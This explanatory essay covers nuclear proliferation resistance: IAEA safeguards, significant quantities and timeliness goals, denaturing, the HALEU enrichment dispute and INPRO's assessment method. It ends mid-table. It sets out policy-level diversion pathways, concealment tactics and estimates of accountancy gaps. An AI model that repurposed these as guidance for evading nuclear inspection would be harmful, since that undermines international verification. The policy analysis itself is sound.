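# Proliferation resistance and safeguards by design: built-in barriers and outside inspection in nuclear energy and AI

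## Two kinds of barrier against diversion by a state

Nuclear power stations and the factories that supply them handle materials that can also be used in weapons. Since the 1940s, governments and engineers have tried to spread nuclear power without spreading nuclear weapons, using two kinds of barrier. The first is built into the technology, such as fuel that makes poor weapon material or a plant that is hard to alter. The second is imposed from outside through treaties, export rules and inspection. Specialists use the term *proliferation resistance* to mean how much these barriers hinder a state that wants nuclear weapons.

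The Rokkasho Reprocessing Facility in Japan is designed to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel so that it can go into fresh fuel. The same plutonium could go into a bomb, and eight kilograms might be enough. Analysts ask what would stop a *host state*, the state that owns or houses a nuclear system, from making a bomb, whatever its actual intentions. If the Japanese government decided that it wanted one, guards at the gate would not help, since they would answer to the government. The remaining barriers would be the difficulty of the work, Japan's treaty promises, and the chance that somebody abroad would notice in time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects civil nuclear plants, relies on equipment inside Rokkasho to detect diversion in time. Whitlock (2024), in *Safeguards by design*, lists process monitors and samplers that run unattended, along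 with instruments for joint use.

### Uranium, plutonium and reactors

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily and keeps a chain reaction going. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235. Light-water reactors, the ordinary kind of power reactor, burn fuel with less than 5 per cent, but bomb designers want far more. The IAEA calls uranium *low-enriched* (LEU) below 20 per cent and *highly enriched* (HEU) from 20 per cent upwards. A state would have to process LEU further before using it in an explosive. The current edition of the agency's safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) classes HEU as direct-use material, which can be used in a weapon without further enrichment.

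*High-assay low-enriched uranium* (HALEU), enriched to 10 to 20 per cent, falls just under the line. It is the preferred fuel for many proposed small reactors, according to *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), a note from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), and it has led to a dispute over whether the line is in the right place. In *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, Kemp, Lyman, Deinert and colleagues (2024) wrote that the promoters of these reactors appear to disregard old worries about proliferation. Kemp and colleagues want Congress to keep reactor fuel below 10 to 12 per cent enrichment, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA Administrator responds to Science story on weaponizable HALEU*. The American Nuclear Society published a rebuttal, but both sides asked the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to evaluate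 the risk, according to the IPFM note.

Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, but reactors make it when uranium-238 captures a neutron and then decays twice to become plutonium-239. If the operator removes the fuel early, the plutonium is nearly all plutonium-239 and is called *weapon-grade*. Power companies leave fuel in much longer to get more energy from it, so heavier isotopes build up and the plutonium becomes *reactor-grade*. The grade affects *material attractiveness*, which is how useful a material would be to someone seeking a weapon, compared with other materials. It does not affect the IAEA's classification, which counts all plutonium as direct-use material unless 80 per cent or more of it is plutonium-238. Plutonium from power reactors contains far less plutonium-238 than that.

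Spent fuel from a light-water reactor is about 1 per cent plutonium, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005), a critical paper that draws on work at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The plutonium is mixed with fission products so hot and radioactive that operators usually let the fuel cool for 180 days or longer before *reprocessing* it, which means chemically separating the useful material from those products. A large commercial reprocessing plant is a huge undertaking, but a government in a hurry would not need one. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of a small, crude plant that could be running four to six months after construction began and produce its first ten kilograms of plutonium metal about a week later. The estimate was made only on paper, though by people who knew the chemistry.

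Fast reactors, which lack the material that slows neutrons in an ordinary reactor, come up often in this debate because they can either breed plutonium or burn it. With a *blanket* of uranium-238 around the core, a fast reactor can produce more plutonium than it uses; arranged differently, it burns plutonium up. In the Los Alamos paper *Proliferation Resistance for Fast Reactors and Related Fuel Cycles*, Pilat warns that a burner can become a breeder again and examines two ways a state might exploit a fast reactor. It could formally remain within its treaties while secretly placing uranium targets in the blanket and removing them once they contain plutonium. Or it could leave the treaty and produce plutonium openly, which is called *breakout*. Inspection is much less useful against breakout because the state no longer cares about being detected. Pilat sees some possible value there in designs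 that physically limit how much weapon-grade plutonium the reactor can make, provided the state cannot easily undo those limits.

### A state is not a thief

A thief has to get plutonium past the guards, survive handling it and process it chemically in hiding. A host state controls the guards and may also have shielded rooms with remote manipulators, trained staff and months to do the work. Zentner's book chapter *Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, therefore distinguishes proliferation resistance from *physical protection*, the defence against theft and sabotage by groups other than the host state.

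A design choice that works well against a thief can work badly against a government. Some advanced reprocessing schemes leave the plutonium mixed with other radioactive elements. Cochran grants that this would hinder an insider trying to steal some, but he expects that a state could purify enough plutonium for a bomb in a small shielded cell within a few days. According to Pilat, the radiation that deters a thief also makes it harder for inspectors to measure how much plutonium is there.

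### How the IAEA checks

*IAEA safeguards* are the measures the agency uses to verify that nuclear material and plants stay in peaceful use. They rest mainly on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Every party except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful activities. The five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voluntarily offer selected facilities for safeguards, while India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards on specified items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

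A government tells the IAEA about a new plant as soon as it decides to build it, and later supplies the layout, the routes that material will take and the accounting procedures. Once the plant is running, the operator records all nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays, and inspectors compare these records with what they find. They can count fuel assemblies, but they have to weigh, sample and analyse powders and liquids. Between visits, seals and cameras give them evidence of whether anyone has opened a container or moved its contents. Inspectors also check the building against its drawings and wipe surfaces for stray particles, because even a few grains of highly enriched uranium are hard to explain in a plant that should make only low-enriched uranium.

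Inspectors look for two kinds of cheating at a declared plant. *Diversion* removes declared nuclear material from peaceful use, and *misuse* uses the plant for undeclared production, as with Pilat's hidden targets. A state may combine them in a *pathway*, a sequence of steps from a civil system to a weapon. In one IAEA example, a state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant and converts the product to metal at an undeclared site. The agency expects a state to conceal such steps, for example with dummy fuel assemblies, false records, or material borrowed from another plant during an inspection.

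Hidden sites became an urgent concern in the 1990s, after undeclared nuclear activities were discovered in states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The IAEA has since looked at each country's nuclear activities as a whole, and many states have accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access. IAEA (2014) still kept accountancy and its verification in the field at the core of the system.

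Safeguards aim to detect a diversion early enough for other countries to act, and to deter it through the risk of early detection, but they cannot physically stop a government. To plan inspections, the agency needs figures for how much material matters and how soon it should detect a diversion. The *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for processing losses. The *timeliness goal* is the target time for detecting an abrupt diversion. It is based on the conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon parts if everything else were ready.

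| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
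| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The timeliness goals come from the 2001 edition of the glossary, in which the IAEA already allowed longer intervals for states where it had found no undeclared activity. The 2022 edition drops these figures from its list of safeguards concepts and treats detection time as one factor in a plan for each state. The 2001 edition also gives 90 per cent as a "high" probability that accountancy will detect a diversion, and 20 per cent as a "low" one.

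The significant quantity is a planning figure, though people often mistake it for the least material a bomb requires, as Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Moore estimates that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that is already too small. Cochran wants a much larger cut, by a factor of about eight, in the figures for direct-use material. He points out that an advisory group proposed the numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines, and that a goal of detecting diversion within a month is too slow when conversion takes 7 to 10 days. He is right about the mismatch, but it matters most with a government that has already built its secret workshops and tested every other part of the weapon, because the conversion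 times assume those preparations.

Measurement is the bigger problem at a plant like Rokkasho. Cochran puts the gap between the books and the measured stock at 0.5 to 1 per cent of what passes through a reprocessing plant. A pilot-scale plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year separates some 800 kilograms of plutonium, so the gap is 4 to 8 kilograms, or up to one significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times as large, and Cochran concludes that the host state of one could take a significant quantity in about a month without detection. His calculation covers only what the accounts would reveal. Process monitors like those now at Rokkasho can help narrow the gap, and they work much better if the builders have left room for them.

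### The definition agreed at Como

Most of the field still uses the definition of proliferation resistance in STR-332, the report of a meeting the IAEA held in Como, Italy, in October 2002. Under this definition, which Zentner quotes, a nuclear system is proliferation-resistant to the extent that its characteristics hinder a state that wants a nuclear weapon or another nuclear explosive. Such a state might divert nuclear material, make some without declaring it, or misuse the technology. The definition does not cover thieves or terrorists.

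STR-332 then sorts the barriers by origin. *Intrinsic features*, such as a reactor core with no room for extra uranium targets, "result from the technical design of nuclear energy systems". *Extrinsic measures*, such as an inspection agreement or an export ban, "result from States' decisions and undertakings".

The split between engineering and diplomacy is not clean, because the definition of intrinsic features also includes those that make extrinsic measures easier to carry out. Suppose an engineer redesigns a fast reactor so that all its fuel passes through a single opening. The plutonium is as useful to a bomb-maker as before, but one detector and one camera can now cover everything that goes in or out. Under the Como definition, the single opening is an intrinsic feature because it comes from the design, yet it is of little use without an inspector. The same is true of brackets, lighting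 and power supplies for the IAEA's cameras. Such features improve a nuclear system's *safeguardability*, the ease with which it can be put under effective and efficient international safeguards.

Specialists do not always agree on which barriers are intrinsic and which are external. Whitlock calls safeguardability an external component of proliferation resistance, and a study by the US National Academies lists the layout of buildings among the external factors in proliferation risk. Both are intrinsic under the Como test wherever they result from design. A plant's built-in resistance therefore cannot be fully assessed before inspection is considered, because some design features add resistance only through inspection.

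Proliferation resistance does not make proliferation impossible. The nuclear engineer William Charlton told a US National Academies workshop that a state can eventually get a weapon and that the question is how much time it needs (National Research Council, *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, 2011).

### Four views of where the effort should go

Some engineers would make diversion difficult through the material and the process themselves. Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory (2019) wants future systems to be inherently resistant by design, for instance by never producing or separating high-quality fissile material. It notes that today's reactors were not built with this in mind.

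Others require both kinds of barrier. INPRO, the IAEA's project on innovative reactors and fuel cycles, makes it a basic principle that neither is sufficient by itself. In *Building Proliferation-Resistance into the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, Bragin, Carlson and Leslie of Australia's safeguards office give institutional measures the leading role and expect technical barriers to at least make breakout slower and harder.

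A third camp would design plants to help inspectors. Zentner sees no technical solution to proliferation and thinks it more productive to ask how a given plant could make verification easier, which is the idea behind *safeguards by design*.

Some people think focusing on barriers is a mistake because the problem is political. Christopher Way, a political scientist at Cornell, told the 2011 workshop that a country that wants nuclear weapons strongly enough will find a way to get them, whatever the United States decides about fuel-cycle technology.

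## Making nuclear material and fuel cycles harder to misuse

A government can expel inspectors, and the NPT lets any party withdraw at three months' notice, but neither step changes the isotopes in spent fuel. People who want difficulty built into nuclear technology start from this difference. The barriers they favor keep working when no inspectors are in the country and when the government changes. *Proliferation-Resistance and Safeguardability of Innovative Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (Bragin, Carlson and colleagues, 2001) treats such barriers as independent of treaties and inspection, which matters most after breakout.

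A technical barrier can be useful even if a state could eventually overcome it. If the material in a state's civil plants is poorly suited to weapons, the state needs more equipment, specialists and time to make a weapon from it, and each addition gives foreign governments another chance to notice and respond. A state that expects this to be slow and expensive may decide not to try.

Designing a plant to close off a route to weapon material also helps inspectors, because the IAEA can then use fewer and less intrusive checks. The agency has to cover every plausible route, and as Bragin and colleagues point out, neglecting one can undermine safeguards however well it watches the others.

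### The hope of denatured uranium and plutonium

The idea dates back to the first attempts to control the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international authority that would run all dangerous nuclear activities itself and license the safe ones to governments and private firms. It is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, whose committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the board of consultants that wrote it.

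The authority could license more activities if someone found a way to make the explosive material unusable in weapons but still usable as fuel. The board called this *denaturing*, after the practice of adding something unpleasant to industrial alcohol so that nobody drinks it. Nuclear material would be denatured by adding another isotope of the same element. Isotopes of an element share the same chemistry, so ordinary chemical methods cannot separate them. To separate them, a state would need an isotope-separation plant like the wartime one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, though a smaller one would do.

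Time magazine called the passage on denaturing the heart and soul of the report, since the plan was to distribute the harmless material freely. Because the technical facts were secret, readers drew their own conclusions about how harmless it would be. Less than two weeks after publication, General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime Manhattan Project, gathered twelve of its leading scientists and engineers to clarify the matter. They included Robert Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, who had both sat on Lilienthal's board.

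Their statement appeared on 9 April in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release. They still expected denaturing to help, but they denied that a control system based on it alone could be safe. A state that had to build separation plants and then process enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably need between one and three years. If the plants already existed, it would need only some months. The twelve therefore thought it unwise to count on a delay of even one year without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

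How long denaturing delays misuse depends on what else the country owns. Other governments can learn that only through inspection or intelligence, so the barrier loses much of its independence.

Denaturing is still used for uranium, though under another name. Low-enriched uranium is uranium-235 diluted with uranium-238, and the IAEA's 20 per cent enrichment threshold in effect marks where the agency considers the dilution sufficient. Denaturing has been much less successful for plutonium, and the IAEA still treats plutonium from power reactors as direct-use material. Pilat considers the board of 1946 too hopeful, but he also observes that the search for a technological answer recurs in the history of nuclear power.

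### From INFCE to TOPS

The idea reappeared in the 1970s, after India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor supplied for peaceful purposes. Between 1977 and 1980, two large studies compared nuclear power systems by how well each would resist misuse. The United States ran the Nonproliferation Alternative Systems Assessment Program (NASAP) alone. The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), convened under the IAEA, included more than 60 nations and international organisations.

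The argument continued after both studies, and in 1999 the US Department of Energy set up a task force, known as TOPS, under its Nuclear Energy Research Advisory Committee (NERAC) to look again for technical ways to increase proliferation resistance. Its sixteen members came from industry, national laboratories, universities and campaign groups, and included Thomas Cochran, the critic of the IAEA's detection goals. They published their findings as NERAC's *Technological Opportunities to Increase the Proliferation Resistance of Global Civilian Nuclear Power* (2000).

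The task force, whose job was to find opportunities, judged that specific civil technologies would probably have "only a modest impact on the overall rate of nuclear proliferation". Governments that wanted weapons had generally built dedicated military programmes instead of using their inspected civil plants. Some had nevertheless used a civil programme as a pretext for buying technology, or had drawn on its equipment and staff. The task force also counted ten countries with enrichment plants, so the assurance that the scientists of 1946 had asked for was by then much harder to give.

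The members described proliferation resistance as "a matter of degree, not an absolute attribute" and asked for better ways to compare one system with another, two decades after INFCE and NASAP. They wanted at least $25 million in new research money for 2002: $15 million to $18 million for intrinsic features, $5 million to $8 million for safeguards and the protection of material, and perhaps $2 million for methods of comparison. Intrinsic features got the largest share although the members considered institutional measures an essential, "if not dominant", part of non-proliferation. Safeguards research already had sponsors in several countries, and NERAC meant the new money to add to their work.

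### What the features are meant to do

The simplest proposal is to leave fuel in an ordinary reactor for longer. This raises its *burn-up*, the amount of energy an operator gets from each tonne of fuel. With a higher burn-up, the operator needs fewer fuel assemblies for the same electricity and produces less plutonium per unit of energy, with more of the heavier isotopes that make plutonium awkward to use in a weapon. TOPS put this first in its programme for intrinsic features because it requires no new kind of reactor. Pilat lists less frequent fuel handling and more radioactive spent fuel as further benefits.

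A host state can cancel much of this by taking the fuel out early. It would lose electricity, and it would have to shut down a light-water reactor to remove the fuel, which outsiders may notice. A thief must take the fuel as the operator left it.

*Long-life cores* would remove most fuel handling. NERAC proposed research on reactors that run for 10 to 15 years between refuellings. A country with a small reactor like this would need little fuel-handling equipment and few specialists, and it would learn less that could help a weapons programme. TOPS was unusual in treating the spread of skills as a problem for designers. A sealed core obstructs both thieves and host states, though a government could force it open. Finding a way for inspectors to verify fuel they cannot see is a problem for safeguards by design.

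Running a reactor longer between refuelings can also require more highly enriched fuel. According to NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026), a newsletter on the agency's non-proliferation work, many designers want HALEU because it allows smaller reactors and longer operating cycles. A core that keeps its fuel sealed inside for ten years may therefore contain fuel that is more useful to a bomb-maker than ordinary reactor fuel.

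*Radiation barriers* rely on the danger of going near the material. Spent fuel fresh from the reactor would kill an unshielded thief, and recovering its plutonium requires heavy shielding and remote-handling equipment. In the 1990s, American planners used this barrier as a benchmark, the *spent fuel standard*, for plutonium from dismantled warheads. They planned to make that plutonium about as hard to recover as the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel, either by irradiating it in a reactor or by immobilizing it with highly radioactive waste.

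The standard only requires warhead plutonium to be about as hard to recover for weapons as the far larger amount in power companies' spent fuel. A state that can reprocess one can probably reprocess the other. The radiation barrier also weakens with time. After the first few years, most of the radiation comes from isotopes with half-lives of about 30 years, so it does little to protect the plutonium in century-old spent fuel.

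Korean, Canadian and American laboratories have worked on a recycling process called DUPIC, which turns spent fuel from a light-water reactor directly into fuel for a CANDU, a Canadian type of heavy-water reactor. Bragin and colleagues list its advantages: the plutonium stays dilute throughout, the material is highly radioactive at every stage, and only finished fuel leaves the building. These features make the material of little use to a thief, but the host state would own a large shielded plant with remote-handling equipment, which it could try to adapt to separate plutonium. To guard against this, TOPS called for recycling plants that owners could not readily modify for that purpose.

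Other proposals keep reprocessing but leave the plutonium mixed with some or all of the other *transuranics* (elements heavier than uranium), such as neptunium, americium and curium. The mixture is hotter and more radioactive than plutonium alone, and in normal operation the plant never produces pure plutonium that someone could take.

*Doped fuel* is a new form of denaturing. A fuel maker would add plutonium-238, which gives off a lot of heat, to make the plutonium in both the fresh and the spent fuel less attractive for weapons. Bragin and colleagues think that small quantities might be enough. They accept that the fresh fuel would be harder to store and handle and that the reactor would behave slightly differently, but they suggest that the IAEA might then apply much lighter safeguards. Because the plutonium-238 would stay mixed with the rest of the plutonium, it would hinder a thief as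 well as a state.

*Thorium fuel* replaces some or all of the uranium-238 from which reactors make plutonium. But thorium absorbs neutrons and turns into uranium-233, which can also be used in a weapon. Designers can denature the uranium-233, making it harder to use in a weapon, by mixing in uranium-238, but then the reactor makes some plutonium again. *Non-fertile fuel* produces neither uranium-233 nor plutonium because it contains no thorium or uranium-238. NERAC also warned that inspectors had little experience with thorium fuel and little technology for measuring it, so a country that switched to thorium could make its material harder to misuse but its accounts harder to check.

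Designers can make the building, as well as the fuel, harder to misuse. Bragin and colleagues suggest limiting the lifting capacity of the cranes around the fuel pond and allowing only a few routes for moving spent fuel. The crane limit works against a thief, who cannot bring a bigger crane, although a government could buy one. The nuclear-policy analyst James Acton has argued that owners can reverse many features of this sort.

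### A project that counts only intrinsic features

American laboratories have recently returned to studying design by itself. *Proliferation Resistance Assessment Methodology* (Chirayath, Chamberlin and colleagues, presented in 2025) describes PRO-AR&FC, a project that began in mid-2024 with NNSA funding. Oak Ridge, Los Alamos, Sandia and the Y-12 complex are working on it together so they can tell reactor companies which design changes would make weapon-usable material harder to produce, extract or use.

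They knowingly depart from the definition agreed at Como. For this project, intrinsic proliferation resistance covers only the characteristics of a plant, system or material that hinder those three steps, so treaties and inspection agreements do not count. The definition also does not specify an adversary, so it could apply to a thief as well as to a host state.

The draft method has twelve attributes, which fall into three groups:

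| Group | What the analysts ask |
|---|---|
| Reactor | How much fissile material could it produce each year for its power? How much nuclear material builds up on the site over ten years? What mass, what volume and how many separate items would someone have to remove to obtain one significant quantity? |
| Fuel, fresh and irradiated | How much time and how many steps would conversion to metal take? How much heat and radiation would the material give off, and how much of it would a weapon need? |
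| Facility | Can the operator refuel while the reactor runs? Are there special remote tools, or spare space in which to irradiate targets? |

The team is trying the method on a large light-water reactor and four advanced types: a small pressurised-water reactor, a sodium-cooled fast reactor, a pebble-bed reactor and a molten-salt reactor. It runs each case for normal operation and for specific kinds of misuse, which is sensible because a host state could depart from normal operating procedures.

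The answers to these questions can conflict. A pebble-bed reactor burns many thousands of small fuel balls, called pebbles, each containing very little nuclear material. Anyone diverting material would have to remove a great number of them, which makes diversion harder. But operators add and remove pebbles while the reactor is running, and the project lists refuelling during operation among the features that could enable proliferation.

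Advice to a reactor company can reasonably leave out inspection, because the company can change its reactor's core but cannot negotiate a safeguards agreement. As a result, though, none of the twelve attributes covers safeguardability, so a designer would get no credit for routing all the fuel through one opening to make it easier to inspect. A company that worked only to improve its results on this list could even make inspection harder, for example by choosing more radioactive fuel.

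The NNSA says that by July 2026 it had worked with ten American companies on security and safeguards, and was adding advice on proliferation resistance as a third service. It gives the example of adjusting a reactor core to make as little plutonium as possible without losing performance.

### How much protection poor plutonium gives

High burn-up and doping both work only if some plutonium is much worse for weapons than other plutonium. The Generation IV evaluation method ranks materials when it scores a system. The Institute for Transuranium Elements, a European Commission laboratory in Karlsruhe, also developed a way to compare materials by the amount needed for a weapon and the heat, neutrons and gamma radiation they give off. On the Karlsruhe measure, reactor-grade plutonium gives off roughly ten times as much heat and ten times as many neutrons as weapon-grade plutonium, while the amount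 needed rises only a little. Bragin and colleagues, three of whom worked at the institute, conclude that reactor-grade plutonium is less suitable for weapons, and say the IAEA could take such differences into account when deciding how much to inspect.

In 1997, the US Department of Energy judged that a state or subnational group could build a working weapon from reactor-grade plutonium with technology no more sophisticated than that of first-generation bombs (quoted in Kemp, Lyman and colleagues, 2024). The department has also published information about an underground test of a device that used such plutonium.

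These findings are compatible. The tenfold difference is real and would inconvenience a weapon designer, but the department did not think it would stop one, whether working for a state or with stolen material. The safe conclusion is that a poor isotopic mix does not justify lighter guarding or less inspection once someone has separated the plutonium. Doped fuel might be a greater obstacle to making a weapon than ordinary reactor-grade material, but if it were rewarded with much lighter safeguards, as proposed, inspectors would give up a check they control in return for a difficulty whose size is uncertain.

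How much plutonium quality matters to a host state also depends on its timetable. Pilat expects a government in a hurry during breakout to take whatever plutonium is available, which in the fast-reactor designs he examined would have relatively high burn-up. A government with more time would run the reactor to make better material. Low plutonium quality therefore stops neither government, though the first has to accept somewhat worse material and the second needs some extra time.

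### Plutonium left in a mixture

Mixing plutonium with other transuranics is more promising because it avoids producing pure plutonium. But Pilat finds that fresh fast-reactor fuel containing this mixture is only slightly less attractive for weapons use than unirradiated reactor-grade plutonium. This is consistent with Cochran, who expects that a state could finish separating the plutonium quickly in a small shielded cell.

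The radiation can also help inspectors. Workers have to move the fuel behind shielding with remote equipment, which leaves fewer places where it can enter or leave, so in principle inspectors can watch those places more closely. The shielding gives some protection against thieves as well. But the mixture makes the plutonium harder to measure, so inspectors would have to rely more on cameras and seals, and the reactor's liquid-metal coolant may already prevent them from seeing the fuel.

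The mixture, then, does little by itself to hinder a host state, and helps mostly by making movements easier to watch. It helps more against thieves. President George W. Bush launched the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, a recycling programme, in 2006. The argument over it convinced Pilat that officials have to be clear in public about what proliferation resistance can and cannot do.

The advice is timely because the United States is again debating whether to recycle used nuclear fuel. In April 2026 a Virginia think tank, the Energy Innovation Reform Project, argued that three old obstacles, including proliferation risk, had shifted enough to justify a national commitment to recycling. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Recycling Has Reached a Prime Moment* names Christina Leggett as one of the three authors. She directs fuel-cycle technology at the reactor company Oklo and is designing its commercial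 recycling plant in Tennessee. She knows the technology well, and her commercial interest does not make the argument wrong. But Pilat's analysis gives only weak support to a case for recycling that rests on never separating pure plutonium.

### The dispute over HALEU

Most people in the industry considered 20 per cent enrichment the settled limit for denatured uranium. Kemp and colleagues traced that figure to 1954, when the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then controlled American nuclear exports, had Los Alamos study uranium of various enrichments. The commission concluded that fuel enriched below 10 per cent was not usable in weapons in any quantity, but that between 10 and 20 per cent the quantity mattered. It therefore allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20 per cent, but only in small amounts.

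The domestic rules later dropped the condition about quantity. After a new study in the 1960s, the commission's security rules exempted any amount of uranium enriched below 20 per cent, and in 1979 its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), adopted 20 per cent as the lower limit for weapon-usable uranium. The reasons remain classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest it was likely because HALEU was rare, a single research reactor held too little to matter, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would strike several reactors at once. Officials also expected future reactors to run on plutonium, which would have made HALEU seem a minor worry by comparison.

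The American government has been helping to fund more than ten new power reactor concepts whose cores would hold from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of HALEU. If the old limit was safe only because the amounts were small, it no longer has the same justification.

Kemp and colleagues warned that countries with HALEU could be "only days away from a bomb". They proposed limiting enrichment to 10 to 12 per cent, which would make the fuel less useful to both states and thieves. If reactors keep using fuel above that limit, Kemp and colleagues want stricter guarding for any quantity that matters to security. They would move it from Category II, the highest category HALEU now falls under, where the aim is to detect a theft early, to Category I, where guards have to prevent the theft, as they do for comparable amounts of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Stricter guarding would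 not hinder a host state, but the lower enrichment limit would.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, called that phrase inflammatory and unsupported. It made four main points:

- Research reactors around the world have used HALEU for more than 60 years, with no evidence of attempted diversion.
- Turning the fuel into a weapon would be very difficult, and for certain fuel types impossible.
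- The United States should not redefine weapon-usable uranium by itself, because governments set the present categories together through the IAEA.
- Kemp and colleagues asked for an official study and named the result they wanted from it.

The safety record is weaker evidence than it seems, because research reactors hold the small amounts for which the old rule made sense. The argument about fuel types is stronger. In her January 2025 reply, NNSA administrator Jill Hruby also listed the reactor type and the fuel's form and quantity, along with its enrichment, as important to the risk. A single percentage for every design is inevitably crude. The objection to acting alone is also reasonable, because American companies hope to sell these reactors abroad and a domestic limit would not bind foreign suppliers. Kemp and colleagues presented their limit as a reasonable balance given the information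 then available, but it would be hard to make a review that started from that limit look impartial.

Outsiders cannot settle the main technical question in the dispute. According to NNSA, the national laboratories have evaluated HALEU regularly, but their reports are largely classified. Hruby said the agency was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies. Maize's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* reported that the American nuclear industry resisted the idea of an independent study.

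In March 2026 Japan sent 1.7 tonnes of HALEU from a closed research facility to the United States, where it will be used to make fuel for advanced reactors. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), published in August, warned that supply might still fall short of near-term demand. The NNSA presents HALEU as a gain for non-proliferation because it has allowed research reactors to give up highly enriched uranium. That claim is fair for research reactors that used to run on bomb-grade fuel, but it does not apply to a power reactor that could have run on uranium enriched to 5 per cent.

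In June 2026 the NRC proposed a rule that would broadly revise its security requirements. *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), from the American campaign group the Union of Concerned Scientists, is a long critique of the proposal. Edwin Lyman, who co-wrote the *Science* article and directs the group's work on nuclear power safety, objects that plant owners could dismiss their armed response forces and rely on the local police. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that the whole package would save a net $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate.

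The Union of Concerned Scientists nevertheless welcomes one provision of the draft, which it reads as accepting that HALEU is more dangerous than regulators had assumed and requiring owners to protect it better against theft. This would meet part of what Kemp and colleagues demanded on theft. It would not address misuse by a host state that owns the fuel, and the IAEA still sets its threshold for states at 20 per cent enrichment.

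## INPRO's position that neither kind of barrier is enough alone

Features built into a plant can slow a government's attempt to build nuclear weapons, but the delay helps other countries only if somebody notices the attempt. The IAEA's International Project on Innovative Nuclear Reactors and Fuel Cycles (INPRO) calls for every nuclear energy system to have both kinds of barrier. The agency's General Conference approved the project in 2000, after Russia proposed a joint effort on new reactors and fuel cycles, and work began the next year.

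INPRO started from the view that the world would need nuclear power on a large scale. The IAEA's *Guidance for the Application of an Assessment Methodology* (2008) acknowledges that the public and some decision-makers doubted whether nuclear power was sustainable, because of accidents, waste and weapons. INPRO responded with a method that governments can use to check their own plans in six areas: economics, safety, environmental impact, waste, infrastructure and proliferation resistance. According to Bojja and Scherer's *INPRO Methodology for Proliferation Resistance of Fast Reactors and Fuel Cycles* (2025), 46 countries and the European Commission had joined the project by December 2024.

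INPRO's basic principle for proliferation resistance is that a nuclear system should remain an unattractive source of weapon material throughout its life. The system should have both intrinsic features and extrinsic measures for that purpose, and "neither can be considered sufficient by itself". A nuclear system may operate for close to a century, long enough for a country to change governments and allies many times.

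IAEA's *INPRO Collaborative Project* (2021) gives the fullest explanation of why INPRO insists on both kinds of barrier. It reports on a study called PROSA, which tried to simplify the method. Design alone cannot be enough, because any system that uses or produces a significant amount of material such as plutonium or enriched uranium leaves the state something to divert. States cannot rely on inspection alone either, because only the technical difficulties remain after a breakout. The PROSA team gave more weight to inspection, however, and judged the combination by whether the IAEA and other inspectorates could reach credible, independent assurance that a system was not serving a military purpose. By that test, a design feature that only makes plutonium unpleasant to handle counts for less than one that helps inspectors find it.

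### From a principle to a yes or no

A basic principle is too general to check directly, so INPRO breaks it down into *user requirements*, the conditions a system should meet. Each requirement has one or more *criteria*, and each criterion pairs an *indicator*, the thing to look at, with an *acceptance limit*, the target it has to reach. For example, one indicator under the safeguards requirement is how efficiently inspectors can do their work. Its acceptance limit is that the IAEA can carry out all the activities it foresees thoroughly and without undue delay.

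If the system does not meet a limit, the assessor records a gap. The designer may then change the design, or the country may need to pay for research if nobody yet knows how to close the gap. A system counts as sustainable only if it meets all the criteria.

The current version has five user requirements. Scherer, Bojja and colleagues set them out in full in *Application of INPRO Methodology to Fast Reactors and Associated Fuel Cycles*, and Bojja and Scherer list the eleven criteria that go with them.

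| User requirement | What should be true | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State commitments | The state's non-proliferation obligations, commitments and policies, and the way it implements them, are adequate for the aims of the international regime. | Laws and policies; institutions |
| 2. Attractiveness | The system's nuclear technology and material have low attractiveness for acquiring a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive. | Technology; material |
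| 3. Ease of safeguards | The system has intrinsic features and extrinsic measures that "readily facilitate IAEA safeguards". | Effectiveness; efficiency |
| 4. Multiple barriers | The system has multiple intrinsic features and multiple extrinsic measures. | Features; measures |
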